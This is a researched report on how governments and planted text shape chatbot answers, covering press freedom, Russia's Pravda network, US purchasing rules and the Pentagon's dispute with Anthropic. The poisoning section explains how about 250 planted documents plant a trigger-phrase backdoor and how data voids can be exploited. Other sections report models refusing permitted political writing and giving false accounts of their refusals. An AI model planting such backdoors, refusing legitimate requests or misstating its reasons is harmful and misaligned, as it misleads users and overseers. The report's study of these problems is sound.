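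Claude 3 Sonnet's answers were more favourable in the national language 75% of the time where the index rates the state of press freedom "very serious", its worst category, and 54% of the time where it rates it "good". Good Authority reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries in the rerun. The 38th is China, which *Cross-National Audit* plots beside the others as a reference point, using data from the fourth study. Across the newer models, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

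A correlation of that size across countries is unusual, but countries with little press freedom also differ in many other ways. Some are poor and have little online text in their own language, and a model may give vaguer, less critical answers in a language it handles poorly. In the original study, GPT-4o also judged the GPT models and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models, so the judges may have shared the slant they were measuring. The rerun reduced this second problem by using six judges for most of the models, including GPT-5.5. Waight and colleagues call the result correlational and rely on the Chinese studies for the mechanism.

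The researchers found no evidence that governments had tried to influence models in this way. Governments censored newspapers long before chatbots existed, for reasons that had to do with their own citizens. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, adds in UC San Diego's account that the findings do not show companies trying to please those governments either. But governments can now learn from the paper that controlling their press may also affect foreign chatbots. In August 2026, *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* (Wang, 2026) reported that Beijing had launched a plan to produce and export high-quality training data.

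### The Pravda network

Russia's Pravda network is the best-known case in which someone may already be planting text for chatbots to find. Its websites republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The network began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2024, VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed more than 190 Pravda sites. The network published about 3.6 million articles that year.

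In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argued that the network targeted chatbots rather than human readers. They tested ten leading chatbots, which repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. As evidence of intent, they quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not that the network's owners had adopted it or that it worked.

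Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions, and for counting some answers that repeated a claim only to reject it. In their own test in April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from both Manchester and Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, almost all of them from Copilot, and only four of the 34 used the site to support the claim.

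Almost all of the citations were in answers to questions about details that ordinary news outlets had never covered, such as particular claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else has been published. They argue that if Russia had successfully manipulated the models, Pravda sites should also appear in answers to broader questions.

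This does not fully refute NewsGuard. Writing the only article on a subject is a sensible way to get into a chatbot's answer, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a data void on purpose. However, the remedy depends on which explanation is right. A developer would have to clean the training data if planted articles were changing the models' weights, but a single reliable article on the subject might be enough if a search engine finds the planted ones because nothing else exists. The test cannot show how common the problem is, because it used only 13 questions, all in English, on one day.

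Greene and Shapiro (2026) report a much larger test in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Even when the question came from propaganda, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with a propaganda narrative, and the rate was lower for questions from ordinary news. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also questioned it. No model did best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

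The results differ when researchers ask only about data voids, topics that few sources cover. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, which assesses news sites, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims found on pro-Kremlin sites and hardly anywhere else. Each model repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Mistral presented it as true in roughly a third of all its answers, and Claude in about a fifth. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral sometimes said yes and sometimes said there was no evidence.

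Both results can be right, because most questions about the war have many reliable sources and some have none. How often people are misled depends on how often they ask about places like Volnoye, and the companies that hold records of users' questions have not released them.

### How few documents it takes

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which seems at first to suggest that planting text in training data takes very little effort. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and hid a small number of altered documents in the training text. Each altered document began normally, then contained a short trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish whenever the phrase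 appeared.

The attack was unreliable with 100 such documents, but 250 were enough for models of every size, and almost anyone could put that many pages on the web. The researchers had expected the largest model to need more, because it had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text.

A political slant is much harder to plant because other text contradicts it. Suppose that N ordinary documents deal with a question, that a share q of them take the government's side, and that someone plants m more that do. Since pre-training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text, the probability that it takes the government's side moves towards

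(qN + m) / (N + m)

No ordinary document contains the trigger phrase, so N is 0 and the planted documents are the only evidence. The result is therefore 1 for any m, provided there are enough documents for the model to learn from. But if 100,000 documents discuss a political leader and 20% are favourable, adding 250 favourable ones raises that share only to 20.2%. Raising it to half would take 60,000. The formula leaves out a lot, including how a model generalises from related subjects and how post-training changes its answers, but it shows why changing how a model describes a leader takes so many more documents than teaching it to respond to a trigger phrase.

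This is consistent with the finding that 6,400 articles changed Llama 2's answers, because the researchers trained the model on those articles last, with no other text mixed in. Someone who plants pages on the web can't control the order or mix of the training data. A village that nobody else has written about is more like the trigger phrase, because N is nearly 0. An attacker could probably plant a false claim about such a village with little effort, but the claim would not make the model friendlier to Russia in general.

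### Remedies and their costs

A developer who wants less state text in a model must first find it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) released 118 million articles from state and public media, drawn from existing training collections. Each article is labelled by how far the state controls the outlet. The labels rely on web addresses, and by that method state outlets supply only 0.2% of the Chinese pages. Waight and colleagues instead looked for wording that matched known state text, and found 1.64% in a different collection. Only 12% of their matches came from known government or news sites, so a filter that checks addresses would have missed most of them. Matching wording works better, but it requires collecting known state text for every country first.

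Once the developer has found the text, they can delete it or give it less weight by multiplying its part of the training sum by a number below 1. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of the training data and treated some subjects with special care. For example, Russian law punishes people who publicly disagree with the state about LGBT rights, so Russian web pages on the subject mostly express one view. The developers argue that such pages reflect the law and not a real consensus.

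Filtering out state media does the most harm in the languages that need it most. State and public media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the collection that Li and colleagues examined, and state-controlled outlets account for over half of that. A developer who deleted the controlled outlets would lose about a tenth of the Uyghur pages, in a language that already has very little text online. The model might also become worse at recognising propaganda or explaining a government's position. Nobody has shown how much deletion helps, because Waight and colleagues added state text to a model's training data but did not train a model without it.

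Deleting or reweighting data cannot supply articles that censorship prevented people from writing. Alyukov and colleagues recommend supporting journalism on neglected subjects and having search engines warn users about data voids. Independent text is also becoming scarcer because many publishers now block the programs that collect training data. Among pages from state and public media in English web crawls, the share from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last part of that rise mainly to independent broadcasters opting out. State and public media together make up only about 0.2% of English pages, but news is a small part of the web and matters more for political questions. Developers could pay publishers for access, though smaller developers may be unable to afford it.

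A chatbot that searches the web can also search in languages other than the user's. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that 16.7% of chatbots' citations to a country's own outlets went to state-controlled ones when people asked in the national language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Li and colleagues tested a possible correction on 251 disputed territories by giving four models articles from either one claimant's state media or all the claimants' state media. With the pooled articles, every model answered more consistently across languages. Its agreement with Wikipedia, the researchers' standard of fact, also differed less between the language of the country that controlled the territory and the languages of the other claimants. But when the question was in English, the pooled articles led to the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. A chatbot that reads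 every government's account may find several unreliable ones, and each extra search takes time and money.

Blocking particular sites is simpler. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and of 34 answers, the number that drew on those sites fell from 30 to 1. Claude agreed with the false claims about as often as before, although 34 answers are too few to detect anything but a large change. The same stories were presumably available on other sites.

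All of these methods except paying publishers and filling data voids require deciding which outlets count as state media. Li and colleagues used State Media Monitor, a private database with seven levels of control, which they reduced to "controlled" and "independent". It classes Al Jazeera as controlled and France 24 as independent. In 2025 the database moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. Because Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, they counted 58.3% of the American pages in their English data as state-controlled, including articles from years when the database had classed the agency as independent. With the 2022 labels, the rise they found in controlled media would have been from 33% to 82%.

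Publishing the training data, as the developers of the Swiss model Apertus do, would let outsiders test a different list of sources to exclude. If a government wrote the list, it could exclude its critics and keep its own outlets. China's limit on "illegal and unhealthy" sources already lets its government do this.

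## Chatbots that refuse to criticise foreign governments

Text from state media can make a model friendlier to a government. Some models also refuse to help users criticise certain foreign leaders, and it is harder to find out why. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested whether models refuse more often when the target is a government that punishes its critics.

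Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust whose trustees are separate from the company, and the Board states that Meta had no role in the research. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was one of the ten models tested and did not perform well.

### The requests for flyers and poems

In March 2026, the Board tested two models each from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, and one each from Meta and xAI. It chose five "restrictive" jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. Some of these laws are lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch. The five "permissive" jurisdictions, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, either have no laws against criticising the authorities or hardly ever enforce them.

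In each place, the researchers picked as targets a named leader, a high office, an institution such as the House of Lords, and the government as a whole. One request mentioned a protest in the country and asked for a flyer criticising the target. Another asked for a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked the model to justify violence or joke about it. The researchers sent each request five times and collected 13,524 replies. They counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal.

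All the requests were in English and went to copies of the models hosted by Google or Microsoft, with the hosts' optional filters switched off. DeepSeek's own filter therefore did not affect its models' replies, and any restrictions in them probably came from the weights.

The models refused 14% of the requests for critical flyers and poems about permissive jurisdictions, and 34% of those about restrictive ones. After allowing for differences among models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal (refusals divided by fulfilled requests) were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1. Ten jurisdictions are too few for a precise estimate, but even the bottom of that range is a large difference.

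The average conceals very different models:

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4 refused often, whichever government was the target. It declined 47.5% of the requests about Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and 82.5% of those about Taiwan.

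The flyers about named leaders show the pattern in more detail. These are the refusals out of five requests:

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
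| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A country's laws do not predict these refusals very well. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote every flyer against Erdoğan. Taiwan protects political speech, but across all the models it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive ones. Perhaps the models treat Taiwan as sensitive because of its dispute with China.

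The Board sent its requests from an internet address in Australia, and argues on that basis that the models extend repressive laws to people in free countries. But a model reached this way normally sees only the text of a request, and the text did not mention Australia. A request for a flyer for a protest in Saudi Arabia suggests that somebody will hand it out there, where they could be imprisoned for doing so. The Board's own example is a demonstrator in Brisbane protesting about events in China, but the study did not test a request like that. This objection applies less to the limericks, which the models refused less often than the flyers.

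### Opinions about leaders

The three opinion questions asked whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against them. The models refused to answer 41% of these questions for both permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, which does not suggest deference to restrictive ones. But they were more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments.

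Much of that second result may reflect advice about danger. Of the 232 replies that advised against protesting in a restrictive jurisdiction, 57% mentioned "risk" in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 replies that advised against it in a permissive one. The scoring counts both "no, you could be arrested" and "no, the government is doing well" as favourable to the government.

DeepSeek's models are a clearer case of favouritism. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's answers about China's leaders and institutions were favourable, as were 84% of DeepSeek-R1's 56 answers. Only 2% of R1's answers about Turkey's leaders and institutions were favourable, so it does not favour all authorities. Grok 4 Fast was favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 2% of 60 answers. Models that answered more questions had more influence on the averages, and DeepSeek's two models and Llama produced most of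 the difference on protests.

### What could cause the refusals

The Oversight Board did not identify a cause but suspects there is more than one. It suggests that weak differences may come from the training data and more consistent ones from post-training.

Training data could teach a model to associate criticism of a king with crime, or give it few examples of such criticism to imitate. But training data alone cannot explain why Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, unless Google trained them on very different text. Comparing a model's answers before and after post-training would be a better test, but, as with the Chinese models, outsiders rarely have both versions.

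Chatbots may also refuse because their developers are cautious about local law. The companies' terms of use require customers to obey local laws, and a developer might train a model to do the same. To test this, researchers could tell the model that Thailand had repealed its lèse-majesté law, or that an invented country had the same law. If refusals depended on whether the law was in force rather than on which country was named, that would suggest legal caution. Liu and colleagues used part of this method when they compared Chinese, foreign and invented cities.

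General safety training might produce the same refusals without referring to any law, because it teaches models to refuse requests that could get someone hurt. The higher refusal rate for flyers fits this explanation. Researchers could test it by adding to the prompt that the user lives in Brisbane and will hand out the flyer there. If the models are refusing because the flyer could endanger the user, most of the refusals should disappear.

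When requests involved violence, the models refused 94% of those about permissive jurisdictions and 92% of those about restrictive ones. Similar rates are what one would expect of a safety rule, but rates so close to 100% leave little room for a difference to appear. Grok 4 Fast, which refused less often, declined 89% of the violent requests about restrictive jurisdictions and 61% of those about permissive ones.

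Finally, a company may have decided to keep its model from criticising certain leaders, either for commercial reasons or because an official asked. GPT-5.2's nearly equal rates suggest a general reluctance to write political material rather than special treatment of repressive governments. Proving that a government had intervened would require internal documents, or a dated request followed by a change in that company's model but not in its competitors'. To show such a change, researchers would need answers saved before the request.

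### Why the model's own explanation does not help

A chatbot's explanation for its refusal can be wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer about Erdoğan, it said that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". It then wrote all five flyers about Trump and all five about King Charles, so it was not following that rule.

A model explains a refusal without consulting a record of how its developer trained it, so it may cite a plausible policy that does not exist. Visible reasoning, such as R1's list of subjects to avoid, can be unreliable for the same reason. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté for almost every request about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. This suggests that the model associates those laws with the requests, which is a good reason to run the test with the repealed law, but the association may not have caused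 the refusals.

xAI's chatbot Grok provided another example in July 2025, when Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) quoted its comments on a court order against it. Grok wrote that its creators were "likely in talks" with officials at X, the social network it runs on, and would probably comply just enough to keep it running. It gave no sign of having any information about such talks. The court order itself was real, and other sources document it.

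### Turkey's orders against Grok

On 9 July 2025, Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace blocked access to about 50 of Grok's posts. Grok replies publicly to X users who mention it in a post, and some of its replies in Turkish had been obscene. Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, reported that these included vulgarities about President Erdoğan and his late mother, and offensive remarks about religious values and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey.

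Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that prosecutors opened an investigation under laws that punish such insults with up to four years in prison, and that the legal ground for the block was the need to "protect public order". The government argues that the insult law protects the dignity of the president's office, while critics say it mostly serves to silence dissent. The transport minister threatened to block Grok completely if necessary. The Turkish news site bianet initially reported that the court had banned the whole chatbot, but Grok remained available.

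xAI announced that it was removing "inappropriate posts" and had acted to stop hate speech before Grok posted it. The statement did not mention Turkey. Grok had also been praising Adolf Hitler that week, soon after xAI changed its instructions, so the company had reasons of its own to intervene. According to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account, citing national security*, X deleted some of the 50 posts and hid others only from users in Turkey. Hiding a post in one country limits the order to the place where the law applies, whereas deleting it or retraining the model affects everyone.

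In September 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on Grok's entire X account under Article 8/A of the internet law, which covers national security and public order. X had not complied by August 2026, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026). The centre also reports four smaller cases, separate from the 50 posts, in which courts blocked 12 of Grok's posts. The first case was in February 2025, before the order that Reuters described as Turkey's first against content from an AI tool.

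Those 12 posts concerned allegations that a deputy minister's relative got a civil service job without the required exam, that another deputy minister was involved in stock market manipulation, that a university made an irregular appointment, and that a university linked to a politician's wife was involved in fake diplomas. None was blocked for obscenity. Voters might reasonably want information on these matters, and the public order argument is much weaker here than for abuse of someone's dead mother. The stock market order also covered 177 news reports, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*. Blocking the reports may have more effect than blocking the posts, because Grok draws on online news for its answers.

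Turkey uses Article 8/A frequently. The Turkish Freedom of Expression Association, İFÖD, had identified 1,786 decisions under it by the end of 2025. bianet's *Turkey blocked more X accounts in the past three months* (2026) reports that the authorities issued nearly 5,000 blocking orders against X accounts of all kinds from September to November 2026. The Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026) reports that 21 human rights groups urged platforms in October to resist the government's orders. The government cited public safety.

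The known orders restrict particular posts or Grok's account on X, but do not require xAI to retrain Grok or make it avoid a subject. Grok 4 Fast showed no sign of such a change in the Board's test. It wrote every critical flyer and poem requested about Turkey and gave no favourable answers about the country's leaders and institutions. However, the test used a version on Microsoft's servers without the instructions and filters that xAI uses on X, so it provides little evidence of what users in Turkey see.

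### What governments and companies disclose

Grok replies in public, so a court can list its posts and outsiders can find out which ones disappeared. Most chatbots reply in private, so evidence of official pressure on them has to come from the government or the company.

The Oversight Board sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies: six in Brazil, four each in India and the United Kingdom, and one each in Germany and South Africa. According to Asare-Kyei, a Board member, the Board asked whether the agencies had sought users' prompts or models' replies, asked a company to make a model produce or withhold specific information, or asked for a model to promote or avoid particular opinions. It also asked for examples of such requests and their legal basis.

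Twelve agencies, including all those in Brazil and Germany, replied that they had no such information or no relevant policy. Britain's technology department refused because answering would cost too much, and did not respond after the Board narrowed its request. London's Metropolitan Police had no policy and would neither confirm nor deny whether it held the other information requested, citing national security and criminal investigations among other reasons. India's Election Commission cited commercial confidence and trade secrets, and refused again on appeal. The South African department never formally replied.

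These replies do not show that governments are leaving chatbots alone. A refusal to confirm or deny is meant to reveal nothing, since an agency can give it whether or not it has anything to hide. The Election Commission's answer might suggest that it holds relevant documents, but officials sometimes cite exemptions routinely.

A statement that no records exist is better evidence, provided that the agency searched properly, because it makes formal written requests by that agency less likely. It does not rule out a telephone call or a request from another part of the government, and an official can make such a request even if there is no policy on them. The Board also chose countries with workable freedom of information procedures, so the results cannot be extended to countries such as China or Saudi Arabia.

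The companies disclose little more. Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests they receive for users' prompts and the models' replies, how many they comply with, and how many accounts are affected. These figures cover surveillance of users, so they would not include a request to make a model stop criticising a president. OpenAI also publishes a policy on requests to remove or restrict content, under which it considers the effect on human rights and may tell the user concerned unless the law forbids it. Asare-Kyei found almost no information about what governments had asked for.

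Social media companies have reported government requests to remove content for years. The Board wants AI companies to report such requests too, at every stage from training to deployment, and to tell users when a law or an official request has influenced a refusal. Counting requests would be fairly easy, but explaining an individual refusal would be harder because the company may not know the cause if it lies in the training data.

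## United States purchasing rules and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The United States government makes some demands of chatbot companies openly, in its purchasing rules, whereas private pressure from officials rarely leaves a record. These rules bind only companies that sell to the government, but they let officials set conditions on how a model answers and which uses its maker may forbid.

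### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It directs agencies to buy only language models whose developers followed two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

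That last exception makes the neutrality principle milder than it sounds, because a company can apparently sell a slanted model as long as it is open about the slant. The order required the budget office to let companies comply by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or its test results.

The order cites three unnamed models as examples of the problem. One changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first example fits the truth-seeking principle well because a picture of a Viking can be historically wrong. The third fits less well because it is a bad answer to a moral question, which historical records can't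 settle.

### What companies must disclose

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-04 of 11 December 2025, explains how agencies should apply the order. It requires terms on both principles in every new contract for a language model. Where practicable, agencies should also add these terms to existing contracts before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to give their employees a way to report answers that breach the principles.

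The memorandum has two levels of disclosure:

| Level | What the agency requests |
|---|---|
| Minimum, for every purchase | The acceptable use policy; summaries of the model's training, risks and test scores; user guides; a way to send the company feedback about biased answers |
| Enhanced, if the agency wants more assurance | Training steps that affect accuracy; system prompts; the types of output that filters block; bias tests and their methods; changes by a reseller; training done abroad; changes made to comply with another government's rules |

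The memorandum says agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable. Unlike China's standard, it sets no pass mark and prescribes no list of questions. It suggests that companies report tests that use paired prompts on political topics to show, for example, whether a model responds differently to requests to praise rival parties.

An agency could learn from the enhanced list that a developer had altered a model to satisfy China's regulator, the European Union or an American state. But the item on government rules covers every government except the US federal government, so a company would not have to list changes it made to please the White House. The Oversight Board's proposal that companies report all government requests for such changes would close that gap.

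Vought tells agencies to make the disclosure requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the company refuses to correct a breach. A single biased answer does not end a contract. If an agency terminates after giving the company a reasonable period to fix the problem, the executive order makes the company pay to remove the model. That cost is a serious threat to a small supplier, though a large one may care more about losing future contracts.

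The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or the command of troops, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where feasible. Agencies that obtain a model under a free, open-source licence need only check it against the principles before use. The memorandum expires two years after its date unless the budget director decides otherwise, but the order has no expiry date.

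### Who decides what is neutral

The administration bases its case on the difference between buying models and regulating them. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work, but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. Any large customer specifies what it wants. Taxpayers of all political views fund the software federal employees use, and they have reason to object if it favours one side. A developer that dislikes the terms can still sell the same model to everyone else.

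This is a strong argument for requiring accuracy and for requiring companies to disclose their instructions. It is a weaker argument for requiring neutrality, because the buyer also defines what counts as neutral. The order's definition of DEI covers the suppression of facts about race or sex, which almost anyone would call a defect. It also covers the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, which scholars disagree about. A model that fairly summarised the evidence for systemic racism might satisfy the truth-seeking principle and still give an official grounds for complaint under the neutrality principle.

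The neutrality principle would pass the test of reversing the politics if officials applied it to every dogma. But the only dogma the order names is one the administration opposes, and all three of its examples are of left-wing bias. A company worried about its contracts would sensibly look for that bias first. Vought's memorandum leaves out the words "such as DEI" when it restates the principle, which makes the guidance's wording more even-handed, but the order's wording still applies.

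The effect on the public depends on how companies comply. A developer could write a separate system prompt for federal users and leave everyone else's answers unchanged. It could also retrain the model once for all its customers, which might be cheaper. The government's preferences would then affect the answers given to people who never dealt with a federal agency. Only answers saved before July 2025 could help show which happened.

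### The government's own chatbot

The America.gov chatbot raises a different problem. If officials ordered the change that stopped it from commenting on past elections, they were deciding what a government website would say, much as they do with a press release. No private developer had to change its product, and anyone who wanted a direct answer could ask another chatbot.

The change can still do harm. People may treat an official chatbot as a reference work, and if it still answers most questions, they have little way to tell which subjects its operator has removed. But the remedies are the same as for any misleading official statement, such as press scrutiny, criticism from the opposition and elections. A company under pressure to change its own model, by contrast, can bring its own claim in court.

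The truth-seeking principle in M-26-04 is also relevant here, because the memorandum applies to any language model an agency buys. It suggests that agencies may need extra documentation for models that serve the public. Declining to say who won an election is not a false statement, but it is hard to reconcile with giving priority to historical accuracy. But the memorandum's penalties apply only to suppliers. If an agency itself writes the instruction to avoid a subject, no supplier is at fault, so the memorandum gives no grounds to terminate a contract.

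The separation no longer holds if the government asks its supplier to change the model's weights rather than the instructions for one website. Other customers might then receive the government's version without knowing it.

### A licence for any lawful purpose

The General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for other federal agencies, published a draft clause for AI purchases in March 2026 and a revision in June. The proposed terms included a licence to use an AI system for any lawful purpose, a ban on refusals based on the vendor's own policies, and government tests that the agency would not have to disclose.

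A licence for any lawful purpose changes who sets the limits on an agency's use of a model. M-26-04 only calls for a company to hand over its acceptable use policy, but under such a licence, that policy could no longer stop an agency from doing something the law allows. Supporters can point out that legislators and courts answer to the public in a way that a company's policy team does not. However, laws often don't yet cover what a new technology makes possible, and until they do, the company's policy may be the only limit.

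A ban on refusals goes further, because it covers what the model does as well as what the contract permits. Agencies have reason to object to refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged a suitable version. But a ban on refusals based on company policy would apply to safety rules as well as viewpoint rules. If the agency's purpose was lawful, the ban would cover a refusal to write malware as well as a refusal to criticise a politician.

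Keeping test questions secret prevents companies from training their models on them, but it also means a company that fails can't check whether the questions were fair. This matters more for tests of neutrality than for tests of accuracy, because a grader's politics can affect the score. An independent examiner could keep the questions secret from companies while letting someone outside the agency review them.

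### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, was also about a licence to use the model for any lawful purpose. It concerned what the military could do with Claude far more than what Claude says about politics.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute developed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

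Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept this wording. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

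The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred the military's contractors and suppliers from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. He issued the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Michael had both negotiated with Anthropic and written the assessment that it was a risk.

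Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's actions on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined on 8 April to suspend the label under the second statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The news site MeriTalk reported that, as a result, Anthropic could not take part in Pentagon contracts but could continue working with other agencies.

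### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, not for anything Claude had written. To win, Anthropic had to show that its criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without it.

Much of the evidence came from the government's own documents. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after the public announcements. Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and grew further when the company began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth's announcement accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

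The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Judge Lin was not persuaded, because the same restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and praised its work. She saw the continued negotiations as a sign that officials did not fear sabotage.

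Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and a refusal of the contract, and either could have prompted the announcement. Hegseth had also already set the deadline for the next day, so the timing is limited evidence. Michael's complaints about the press are better evidence, because a company's remarks to journalists have little to do with whether its software is safe.

The breadth of the measures also weakened the government's case. Trump's order covered agencies with no national security role, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Judge Lin found that the government had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that the label did not meet the requirements of the statute before her. The only claim she rejected was that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.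 Her ruling allowed the Pentagon to buy from other companies.

### The appeals court's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the label under the other statute, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion. The case depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines a supply chain risk partly as the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function.

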